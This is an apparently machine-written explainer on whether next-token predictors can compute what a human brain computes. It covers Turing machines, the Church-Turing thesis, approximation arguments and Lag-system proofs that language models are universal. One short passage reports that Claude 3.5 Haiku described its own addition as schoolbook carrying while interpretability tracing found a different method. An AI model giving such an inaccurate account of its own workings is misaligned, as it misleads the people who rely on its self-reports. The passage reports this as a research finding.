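# Can a next-token predictor compute everything a human brain computes?

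## What a next-token predictor is and what it means to compute

A next-token predictor takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each symbol that could come next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by running such a predictor repeatedly. Whether a next-token predictor could in principle compute everything a human brain computes is partly a mathematical question, since "compute" has had an exact meaning in the theory of computation since the 1930s. The question is also about what brains do and what would follow if a machine did the same.

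### Tokens and the loop

The symbols are tokens, which are entries in a model's fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a small program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. In an example from John D. Cook's blog post *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turns "Hello world!" into the numbers 9906, 1917 and 0, which stand for "Hello", " world" and "!". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose vocabulary has 201,088 entries. Tokens can also represent things other than text, such as a patch of an image, a sensor reading or a movement.

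Given the tokens so far, s₁ … sₙ, a next-token predictor outputs p(sₙ₊₁ | s₁ … sₙ), the probability of each possible next token. Most language models compute this with a transformer, a neural network that processes all the tokens in its context window in a fixed number of layers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can read at once, 131,072 for the gpt-oss models. The weights don't change after training, so Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, treat the whole network as one fixed function from a window of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary.

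A distribution is not yet a text. To get one, a decoding rule picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the predictor again on the longer sequence. This is autoregressive decoding. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the steps, so for a model that writes digits separately:

p("4", "2" | "27 + 15 =") = p("4" | "27 + 15 =") × p("2" | "27 + 15 = 4")

The rule may pick a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The network gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at temperature zero the rule always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses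 greedy decoding in its proofs because it makes the output deterministic, so the same prompt always leads to the same text. The loop is then a function from strings to strings, which is the kind of object studied in the theory of computation.

### One sum, answered two ways

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token probabilities. It uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, runs all 36 of its layers for each token it produces.

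Suppose a model gets the text "27 + 15 =" and must answer immediately. It then has only one or two passes to compute the sum, depending on its tokenizer. Meta's Llama 3 has tokens for numbers of up to three digits, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains, so it can produce "42" in one pass. Google's Gemma writes one digit per token and needs two passes. The first pass must already account for the carry from 7 + 5, or it will produce a 3 instead of a 4. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models that had only ordinary next-token pretraining, with no tuning for arithmetic or for following instructions, and they got between 98.5 and 100 percent of simple additions right.

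*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 inside the pass. Its method differs from schoolbook addition in that one pathway in the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. For 27 + 15, the same method would give "about 40" and "ends in 2", and 42 fits both. The tracing technique replaces parts of the network with simpler ones that only approximate them, so this account is partial.

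If the model can write before it answers, it might produce "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1. 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The answer is 42." These intermediate tokens are a chain of thought. A separate forward pass produces each token and can read everything written so far. When the model reaches the tens column, the carried 1 is already in the text, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. If the written solution takes thirty tokens, a 36-layer network has gone through 1,080 layers in sequence instead of 36.

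Writing out intermediate steps is unnecessary for 27 + 15, but it can determine whether a model solves a harder problem. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without a long chain of thought did excellently at addition, but none scored above 60 percent on multiplication or division. Models that did better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one calculation. The gpt-oss models show the same effect with the weights held constant. Without outside tools, the larger model scored 50.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when set to reason briefly and 92.5 percent when set to reason at length.

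Long chains of thought like these come partly from further training. In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Anthropic's glossary for developers describes later stages of fine-tuning and training on human feedback. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach gpt-oss to reason in writing and use tools. These later stages change which tokens the model is likely to produce, but it still produces them one at a time, in the same loop.

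### What "compute" means

A mathematical function assigns an output to each input. Addition, for example, assigns 42 to the pair 27 and 15. A function is defined only by which output goes with each input, not by how the output is found, so adding digit by digit with carrying computes the same function as combining the sum's rough size with its exact last digit.

For a function to be computable there has to be a method that always gets the output, and the usual way to make "method" exact comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape, divided into squares, that never runs out. It reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules tells it, for each condition and symbol, what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition to take up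 next. One of Turing's own examples needs four conditions:

- In condition b, print 0, move right and go to condition c.
- In condition c, move right and go to condition e.
- In condition e, print 1, move right and go to condition f.
- In condition f, move right and go back to condition b.

This machine starts on a blank tape and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 forever, leaving a blank square after each digit. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input for which the function has a value, eventually stops with that value on its tape.

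In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by rote, and Turing modeled his machine on one, justifying each feature by what such a clerk can do. The clerk can take in only so many symbols at a glance, which is why, in Turing's example, 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are hard to tell apart. The clerk also has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, since with infinitely many, some would be too close to tell apart. Turing then imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. Together, the note and the tape record the whole state of the work. This is rather close to autoregressive decoding, where each forward pass does a bounded amount of work and the text carries the result forward.

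Turing also showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a string of symbols, or as a single number. The table above becomes a 47-digit number. This description can be written on a tape for another machine to read. Turing designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any Turing machine and does what that machine would do. A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program that a Turing machine can run, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory.

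The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a definite procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines such a procedure as a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in finitely many steps, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and that requires no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who reached it separately in the 1930s. Their definitions were very different but picked out exactly the same functions, as did every later attempt. Hardly any logician doubts the thesis, but it is not a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion. Turing called the arguments for it "appeals to intuition".

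People often take the Church-Turing thesis to claim more than it does. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects passages in which well-known philosophers credit Turing with showing that a universal machine can compute whatever any machine can. Turing proved that it can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can, and argued that this includes whatever a human clerk can compute by following rules. It isn't obvious that a brain is limited to what such a clerk can compute, so extending the claim to brains requires the physical Church-Turing thesis, the stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

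Some functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose some procedure always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program q that takes a program p as input, uses the procedure to find out whether p would halt when run on its own text, and then loops for ever if p would halt and halts if p would not. When q is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is impossible, so no such procedure exists. Turing usually gets the credit, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor this proof in his 1936 paper, which settles a close equivalent. The proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name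 in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it is still easy to tell whether many particular programs stop.

### Three questions inside "can in principle"

A brain does not handle tokens, so to compare it with a next-token predictor, we can let tokens represent sensory input and bodily actions. The brain's function is then a mapping from all sensory input so far to a probability for each thing the person might do next. People dispute whether this mapping is computable and whether tokens can capture it. Even someone who grants both points can mean three different things by asking whether a next-token predictor could "in principle" compute it.

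The existence question is whether some next-token predictor, however built, computes what a brain computes. A table that lists every possible sequence of tokens up to some length, with the right next-token probabilities beside each, counts for this question even though nobody could build it. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, there are more than 10¹⁰⁶ sequences of just twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

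The fixed-model question is whether one model could compute everything a human brain computes with its weights, numerical precision and context window all fixed, as they are in any model that people use. Cui and colleagues criticize the literature for confusing this question with an easier one. Many proofs that transformers are universal let the context window or the precision grow with the length of the input, so they apply to a family of ever larger models rather than to any single model.

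Another question is whether training on data that people can actually obtain would produce such a model. Answering yes to the other two questions would not settle this one. Lewandowski and colleagues report that even networks with random, untrained weights can run any program under a suitable decoding scheme, and they conclude that training makes a model easier to program without adding to what it can compute. If so, universality is not evidence that a network has learned anything, since a random network is also universal but cannot hold a conversation.

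All three concern outputs, and matching a person's outputs is not the same as having the same mind. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A person would explain it that way, but the researchers had found a different method in the network. Both methods give the same answer. No definition of "computable" settles whether a system that matched all of a person's outputs would also understand or feel anything.

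### The main positions

Some people argue from universality that a computer could simulate the brain like any other physical system, and that a next-token predictor could run that simulation because it can run any program. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the related argument that brains learn by predicting their next sense-data much as models learn by predicting tokens, so "just a predictor" describes both or neither.

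Some critics argue that the brain does something no program can do. Others accept that what the brain does is computable, but think a model can't learn it from text alone, without a body to connect words to things. A more technical objection is that the universality proofs assume unlimited memory or precision, which no real model has. Another is that a suitable network may exist, but training may never find it, or may find one too slow to be useful. Some critics would deny that the predictor had a mind like ours even if all these objections were answered.

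## The argument from universality

The argument that a next-token predictor could do whatever a brain does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a brain does is computable. Some Turing machine could work out, from all of a person's sensory input so far, the probability of each thing the person might do next.
2. A next-token predictor can be universal. Run in a loop, with enough memory, it can carry out any program that a Turing machine can.
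3. So some next-token predictor computes whatever a brain does.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the first premise as a condition, writing that "if one accepts that abilities such as reasoning … can be performed by a computer", then any universal Turing machine can perform them too. Their proof concerns the second premise. They got Meta's Llama 4 to carry out every rule of a small universal system, and the result holds if the text that the model reads and writes can grow without limit. They did not try to prove anything about brains, so the first premise remains an assumption.

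A universal machine receives its program as part of its input, which for a language model is the prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that every computable behaviour has a prompt that produces it. If the first premise is true, some prompt would therefore make Llama 4 respond as a particular person would, provided the model had unlimited memory and time and wrote out many intermediate steps between actions. Nobody knows what that prompt is or how long it would have to be.

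### Who accepts the premises

In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika defend both premises, writing that the brain is computational and that the networks behind language models are "provably capable of any computation". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He wrote that the human brain and AI foundation models "are approximate Turing Machines", and that a general system of this kind can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Universality alone does not support that last claim, since a machine may be able to run a program that it could never have learned.

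Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated the first premise on its own in a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him as saying "The brain is a biological computer" and reports that he asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things.

Some opponents of machine minds also accept this premise. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle denies that a program simulating the brain would have a mind, but he finds it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather. He reasons that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. This is true, but it leaves open whether the brain can be described that way.

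### The brain as a physical system

The Church-Turing thesis cannot fill that gap, because it concerns only rote calculation by a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls treating the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions as evidence about the limits of every machine the "equivalence fallacy". What a machine can do depends on physics. The logician Robin Gandy pointed out in 1980 that Newtonian mechanics allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and some machines with such parts could calculate things that no Turing machine can.

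Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". Such systems include any physical object on which one can experiment, and so include brains. A machine operates by finite means if each of its steps takes at least some minimum time, moves and depends on only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that one can write down in full. It simulates a system perfectly if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. If the system behaves randomly, the machine must produce each result with the same probability as the system does. A next-token predictor for a brain would have to meet this same standard, since it also outputs probabilities.

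Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument but set out clearly how it applies to the brain. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system. Physical laws govern how it changes, and in quantum mechanics a closed system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as one likes. A brain is not a closed system, but the function in question takes sensory input as given, so the simulation doesn't have to include the rest of the world.

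Deutsch drew the same conclusion in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012). Artificial general intelligence "must be possible", Deutsch wrote, because some program can emulate any physical object in as much detail as one wants, given enough time and memory. Deutsch also wrote that the field had made no progress at all towards it in six decades. Deutsch saw no conflict between the two claims, because one can't tell from the principle what the program would be.

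Language models run on ordinary computers, and a Turing machine does not satisfy the principle as Deutsch worded it. Quantities in classical physics vary continuously, while the possible finite inputs to a Turing machine form a list, and no list includes every point on a continuous scale. The usual remedy is to require only an approximate simulation. Quanta Magazine (2015) gives a version of the principle in which the simulation must be efficient and accurate to any chosen degree, but not exact. *Is machine consciousness impossible?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same remedy to the brain, arguing that computable functions can approximate its continuous signals as closely as one likes.

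Quantum effects in the brain would not change this. Deutsch's quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, adds that the running times of the two machines differ by at most an exponential factor. An ordinary computer might be too slow to simulate a quantum brain in practice, but it would still compute the same functions.

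Deutsch compares the principle to the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No thermometer could refute that law, because none could distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it. Likewise, no experiment could refute the principle, because none could rule out all of the infinitely many programs that might simulate an object. The principle does gain support when well-tested theories obey it. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had derived the approximate version from the laws of physics as of 2015, partly because physicists did not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. It was unclear, for example, whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole.

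This matters for the first premise only if the brain relies on such physics, which Deutsch and most researchers in quantum computation find implausible. Landgrebe and Smith object instead that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable given those equations and that state.

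### A table for a whole life

Another defence of the first premise relies very little on physics. The encyclopedia entry *Computation and the Brain* argues that a Turing machine can execute "any well-defined function", so it can mimic the brain if a mathematical function describes the brain's input and output. This is wrong as stated, because the halting problem is a well-defined function that no Turing machine computes. But the halting problem has infinitely many inputs, and any function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can list each input with its output.

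Aaronson applies this to conversation. People usually decide within minutes, or even seconds, that they are talking to a conscious being, so 10²⁰ bits is a generous limit on what two people, A and B, would exchange before A decided that B was conscious. A table of every possible history of their conversation within that limit, with B's next action beside each one, would be finite, so B's way of responding is computable. Aaronson concludes that computability theory contains no fundamental obstacle to passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine or a person and tries to tell which it is.

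The entries have to be whole histories so that the table can respond differently the second time somebody asks a question. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that a table of single sentences would give the same reply whenever the same sentence came up, as if it had no memory.

Put next-token probabilities beside each history, rounded to thirty decimal places, say, and the table *is* a next-token predictor. It reaches the conclusion of the argument directly, without the premise about universality. Its size is another matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible histories of exactly 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph, is

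50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰

The shorter histories together add only about one part in 50,000 to the number of entries. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry on each atom, the table would need 10³⁹⁰ universes. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any observable process, and a table for histories of just 26 tokens would have more entries than that. The table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could build it.

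A lifetime of sensory input is far longer than a paragraph, but it is still finite. Wolfram estimates in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that the brain has a few million sensory inputs. If three million of them each sent an on-or-off signal every millisecond for eighty years, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, which is within Aaronson's limit for a conversation. The number of possible lifetimes of input would then have about 2 × 10¹⁸ digits.

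This assumes that differences below some size don't affect what the person does. If a person could respond differently to infinitely many shades of grey, no finite table would cover them all. Noise in the nervous system makes that unlikely, and Turing gave his clerk only finitely many states of mind for a similar reason. Wolfram similarly concludes that brains and neural networks both fall short of general computation, because each has a fixed number of neurons and general computation can require unlimited time and storage. A predictor could therefore match a brain without being fully universal.

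The table argument proves little, however. By the same reasoning, the halting problem is computable for all programs shorter than a million symbols, because a finite list of the right answers exists, though no one has a method for writing it. Aaronson therefore advises people who think machine intelligence is impossible to argue about resources. They could conjecture, for instance, that any program able to pass the Turing test must be almost as large as the table. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, and the brain, with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, seems to be a counterexample unless it does something that a computer can't do efficiently. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a subtler possibility, that a compact program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. The remaining objection is that producing the right outputs is not enough. The philosopher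 Ned Block used such a table to argue that sensible answers do not prove intelligence.

### Networks that come close enough

A neural network can replace the table. The mathematical result behind this is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of artificial neurons between input and output. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar result. Such a network computes

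g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₖσ(aₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is a list of n input numbers and k is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron j multiplies the inputs by its weights aⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and passes the result through σ, a fixed S-shaped curve. The output is the sum of the results, each multiplied by a weight cⱼ. The theorem says that for any continuous function f on inputs between 0 and 1, and any error ε greater than zero, there are a k and a set of weights for which

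|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in that range.

The case of one input shows why. A very steep S-curve is almost a step, and a sum of steps is a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve closely if the steps are narrow enough. For a curve between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, about fifty steps keep the error within 0.01. With ten inputs, dividing each input's range just as finely gives 50¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷, so this crude method soon becomes as impractical as the table. Other constructions may need far fewer neurons, but the theorem does not guarantee that a small network is enough.

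If a brain's responses vary continuously with its inputs, some network can match them to within any error one chooses, and running a network is a computation. For a next-token predictor, the errors could add up because each token becomes part of the next input, but they add up slowly. Suppose that after every possible history, the network's probability for any set of next tokens is off by at most ε. Then over n tokens, its probability for any set of texts is off by at most nε. With an error of one in a million per token, the total after 10,000 tokens is at most 1 percentage point. The network only has to give each possible text nearly the right probability. It doesn't have to produce the same words as the person on a given day, because no random process could be expected to do that.

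The theorem covers only continuous functions, and a network cannot closely match a function everywhere near a sudden jump. This doesn't matter when the inputs are tokens, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of separate points, so some network reproduces every entry in the table as closely as one likes. The theorem also covers only a bounded range of inputs. A network of the kind above has a largest possible output, so it can add numbers up to a thousand as accurately as one wants but must fail on large enough ones. A large enough range would still be sufficient here, because a human life is bounded.

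The most serious limit is that the theorem proves suitable weights exist but does not show how to find them. Landgrebe and Smith agree that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but they stress that training on finite data may never find those weights. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate, whereas people and their surroundings keep changing. That objection is weaker if the function takes a person's whole history as its input, because learning something new then changes the input rather than the function.

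### Tokens for brain states

A next-token predictor may be able to do more than talk, because its tokens don't have to be pieces of text. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a model trained on fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. The scans are cut into tokens, and the model predicts the next "thought token".

Real fMRI scans are much too coarse to record everything a brain does, but we can imagine a scan whose tokens record which of the brain's 86 billion neurons fire in each millisecond. Each neuron takes one bit, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so one millisecond takes about 5.5 billion tokens. If firing alone does not determine what happens next, more tokens can record synapse strengths, chemical levels and whatever else matters. A predictor that gave the right probabilities for all these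 tokens would work out the brain's next state, and running it in a loop would simulate the brain.

Predicting one token at a time loses no generality, because the probability of any sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, whether the sequence records a conversation, a chess game or a brain's activity. Next-token prediction requires the output to be a series of symbols from a fixed list, but it does not limit what the symbols stand for or how much calculation goes into each probability. Existing systems already use some of this freedom. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point to networks of the same general kind that control robots and model sound and video.

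The LessWrong post uses the example to make a different point, that predicting something well does not require working the same way. A person can predict what a short Python program will print without following the steps a computer would. Similarly, a predictor of brain states might get every probability right by a method no brain uses.

### Which question each support answers

Together with the second premise, Deutsch's principle supports a yes to the existence question. It does not answer the fixed-model question, which allows no growth in memory, because a predictor may need more memory as it runs a simulation. For scale, the 131,072-token window of the gpt-oss models would hold one millisecond of firing for about two million neurons.

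The finite table answers the existence question without the second premise, for a life of limited length. The approximation theorem also supports a yes to the fixed-model question in a purely mathematical sense, because once the allowed error and the range of inputs are set, the network it guarantees has a fixed size and fixed weights. But that network might be as impossible to build as the table, and the theorem does not show that any transformer in use is large or precise enough. None of the three supports helps answer the training question.

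The easiest question is whether such a predictor exists in principle, because one example is enough to settle it, even one that is too big to build, is impossible to find and takes longer than the age of the universe to run. To defend the answer no, one has to show that a person does something in a finite life that no program can even approximate. Even strong objections about size, speed or training data don't establish this.

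## How a next-token predictor can run any program

The second premise of the argument from universality is that a next-token predictor, run in a loop with enough memory, can carry out any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proved this for a language model that Google had already released, without altering its weights. The paper showed how a string of tokens can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, so that the model only has to follow a finite list of rules.

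Earlier proofs mostly concerned networks built for the purpose. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that a transformer with suitable weights can imitate a Turing machine if it calculates with unlimited precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) summarises a later version, in which each decoding step encodes one step of the machine. In the lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines*, Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) call the popular version of the result, "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1", too informal because the theorem assumes intermediate steps and a simplified kind of attention. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead connected an already trained model, Flan-U-PaLM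 540B, to an external memory. The model passed all 29 checks needed to run a universal Turing machine, but the prompts were brittle, and Schuurmans could not get it to follow if-then-else instructions reliably. The set-up also needed small parsing programs to move text between the model and the memory. The 2024 proof needs neither the memory nor the parsers.

### Reading from the front, writing at the end

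When a text outgrows the context window, the usual loop drops the oldest tokens and predicts the next one from the most recent. Whatever it drops is lost to the calculation. Schuurmans and colleagues use a different loop. The window starts at the front of the string, the model's output goes on the end, and the window then moves forward by one token. If the string begins with n tokens, the window holds N, and each step adds one token, the token added after k earlier steps is

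s(n + k + 1) = M( s(k + 1), …, s(k + N) )

where M is the model under greedy decoding. The window eventually passes over the whole string, however long the string is. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this might seem "peculiar", because a model learns to predict the token just after its window, and here its output may land thousands of tokens further on. If the input fits in the window, the loop is the same as ordinary decoding. It matters whether the loop counts as part of the model, since Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer of fixed precision is not universal but that an agent with a memory is.

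The window never returns to a token it has passed, so the loop may as well delete that token. This makes it a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963 as a variation on Emil Post's tag systems of 1943. A Lag system is a list of rules of the form

x₁ x₂ … → y

with the same number of symbols on the left of every rule. At each step, one finds the rule whose left side matches the front of the string, adds y to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The system stops when it produces a halting symbol or when no rule matches.

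Every deterministic language model corresponds to a Lag system, because one can list the model's output for every possible window. A language model run in this loop can therefore compute no more than a Lag system can. Showing that it can compute as much requires a universal Lag system and a model that follows all its rules.

The simplest Lag system has the rule x → x for every symbol, which moves each symbol from the front of the string to the back unchanged. It turns ABCD into BCDA, then CDAB, then DABC, and then ABCD again. The string acts as a rotating queue, so every symbol passes the window repeatedly. Rules that change a symbol as it passes are enough to edit the string.

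### Adding 1 by hand

A Turing machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the last digit. If the digit is 1, the machine writes 0 and moves left to carry the 1. If the digit is 0, it writes 1 and stops. The Lag system below does the same with a window of two symbols. Its rules are similar to, but simpler than, those Schuurmans and colleagues use for moving left. E marks the end of the number, a raised plus sign marks a digit to which 1 must still be added, and x and y stand for any symbols without a plus sign.

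- x y → x
- x 1⁺ → x⁺
- 1⁺ y → 0
- x 0⁺ → x
- 0⁺ y → 1

Adding 1 to a 1 gives 0 and a carry. The rule x 1⁺ → x⁺ passes the carry to the digit on the left, and 1⁺ y → 0 then turns the 1 into a 0. To add 1 to 1011, which is eleven in binary, we start with a plus sign on the last digit.

| Step | Window | Added to the end | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 0 1 1⁺ E |
| 1 | 1 0 | 1 | 0 1 1⁺ E 1 |
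| 2 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 1⁺ E 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1⁺ | 1⁺ | 1⁺ E 1 0 1⁺ |
| 4 | 1⁺ E | 0 | E 1 0 1⁺ 0 |
| 5 | E 1 | E | 1 0 1⁺ 0 E |

After one full turn, the last digit is correct and the plus sign has moved one place to the left. Five more steps give 1 0⁺ 0 0 E, and another five give 1 1 0 0 E, which is twelve. None of these rules stops the process, so the string keeps turning with the answer in it.

### Moving right

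The carry moves left easily because the window always shows a symbol together with its right-hand neighbour, and the output replaces the symbol on the left. A Turing machine has to move in both directions, but information cannot pass directly from left to right, because by the time a symbol reaches the front, its left-hand neighbour has already gone to the back.

The solution uses the fact that the string is a ring. On a ring of n symbols, moving left n − 1 times leads to the same place as moving right once. The hard part is stopping there, because a mark that travels around the ring carries no record of where it began. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with several marks:

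- A stationary mark stays on the square where the move began.
- A fast mark travels left around the ring, over and over.
- A slow mark moves one place left each time the fast mark completes a circuit. The paper compares the two to the second hand and minute hand of a clock, both running counterclockwise.

Eventually the slow mark reaches the square just to the right of the stationary mark, and the window shows the two together. This sets off a final signal, which travels around the ring and turns the slow mark into the machine's new position. The fast mark could not be used for this, because it would have moved on before the signal arrived.

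This is very inefficient. On a string of n symbols, the Lag system takes 2n steps to imitate one leftward step of a Turing machine, and n(n − 1)² + 3n steps to imitate a rightward step within the existing tape. For 100 symbols, that is 200 steps to go left and 980,400 to go right. The inefficiency doesn't affect a proof that something is possible in principle, and other constructions are quicker. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) significantly reduces the number of tokens that a transformer must write for each step of the machine it imitates.

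Each symbol of the Lag system records what is on a square of the tape, which internal condition the Turing machine is in if it is at that square, and which of the travelling marks, if any, is there. To simulate one step of the Turing machine, the Lag system rotates the string until the machine's square reaches the front, applies a rule that rewrites the square, and uses the marks to move the machine left or right. A special symbol marks the end of the tape used so far, and if the machine reaches it, a rule inserts a new blank square. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that this construction works for every Turing machine and that the Lag system needs a window of only two symbols.

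### Two models follow the rules

Neary and Woods published a very small universal Turing machine in 2009, with 15 internal states and two tape symbols. Applying the construction to it gives a universal Lag system with 2027 rules over 262 symbols.

They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put all the rules into a system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every query. At each step the model received this prompt followed by the two symbols in the window and had to produce the right side of the matching rule. After some experimenting, they found a prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, at temperature zero, applied all 2027 rules correctly.

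In January 2026, Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the test with a shorter list of 1857 rules over 249 symbols. A newer version of Gemini passed, but Google has since deprecated that model, so outsiders can no longer check the result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public, and it also passed. They found the prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

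At each step, the model only has to find the right line in the list of 1857 rules it has been given and copy out the end of that line. It does not need to represent what the calculation is for. But it must get every step right, and in 2023 not every model Schuurmans tried could handle even 29 simpler cases.

### Why a finite check is enough

Nobody can test a model on every program, because there are infinitely many. But a universal machine reads its program from the tape, so running a different program changes only the starting string, and the 1857 rules stay the same.

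The proof is by induction. Suppose the string is correct after k steps. Its first two symbols then match one of the rules. The researchers have checked that the model applies each rule correctly, so the string is also correct after k + 1 steps. Since it is correct at the start, it is correct after any number of steps. Similarly, someone who knows the products of all pairs of digits, and carries and adds without mistakes, can multiply numbers of any length.

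An alphabet of 249 symbols allows 62,001 different pairs, but the researchers only had to check the pairs on the list, because no other pair ever reaches the front of a string that starts in the proper form.

The argument depends on greedy decoding with every random seed fixed. A very reliable model would not be enough. If it made a random error once in a million steps on average, it would complete a million steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time, and a single rightward move on a string of 100 symbols takes almost a million steps.

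### One token or two

In the basic form of the loop, each step deletes one symbol and adds one, so the string never changes length and the machine has only as much memory as its input takes up. Computer scientists call such a machine a linear bounded automaton. It can do many computations, including adding 1 to 1011. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer with a window of just two tokens, run in this loop, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of its input.

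Such a machine cannot be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues prove this with results about formal grammars, but a counting argument also shows it. A string of n symbols from an alphabet of 249 has at most 249ⁿ possible forms. If the machine is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated an earlier string and will loop forever. We can therefore determine whether any such machine halts on a given input by running it for 249ⁿ steps and checking whether it has stopped. No method can do this for a universal machine, because the halting problem is not computable.

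The adding machine shows what goes wrong. 111 + 1 is 1000, which needs a fourth digit, and the five rules above have nowhere to put it. The carry passes the first digit and lands on E, where no rule applies. Two more rules fix this:

- x E⁺ → x
- E⁺ y → E 1

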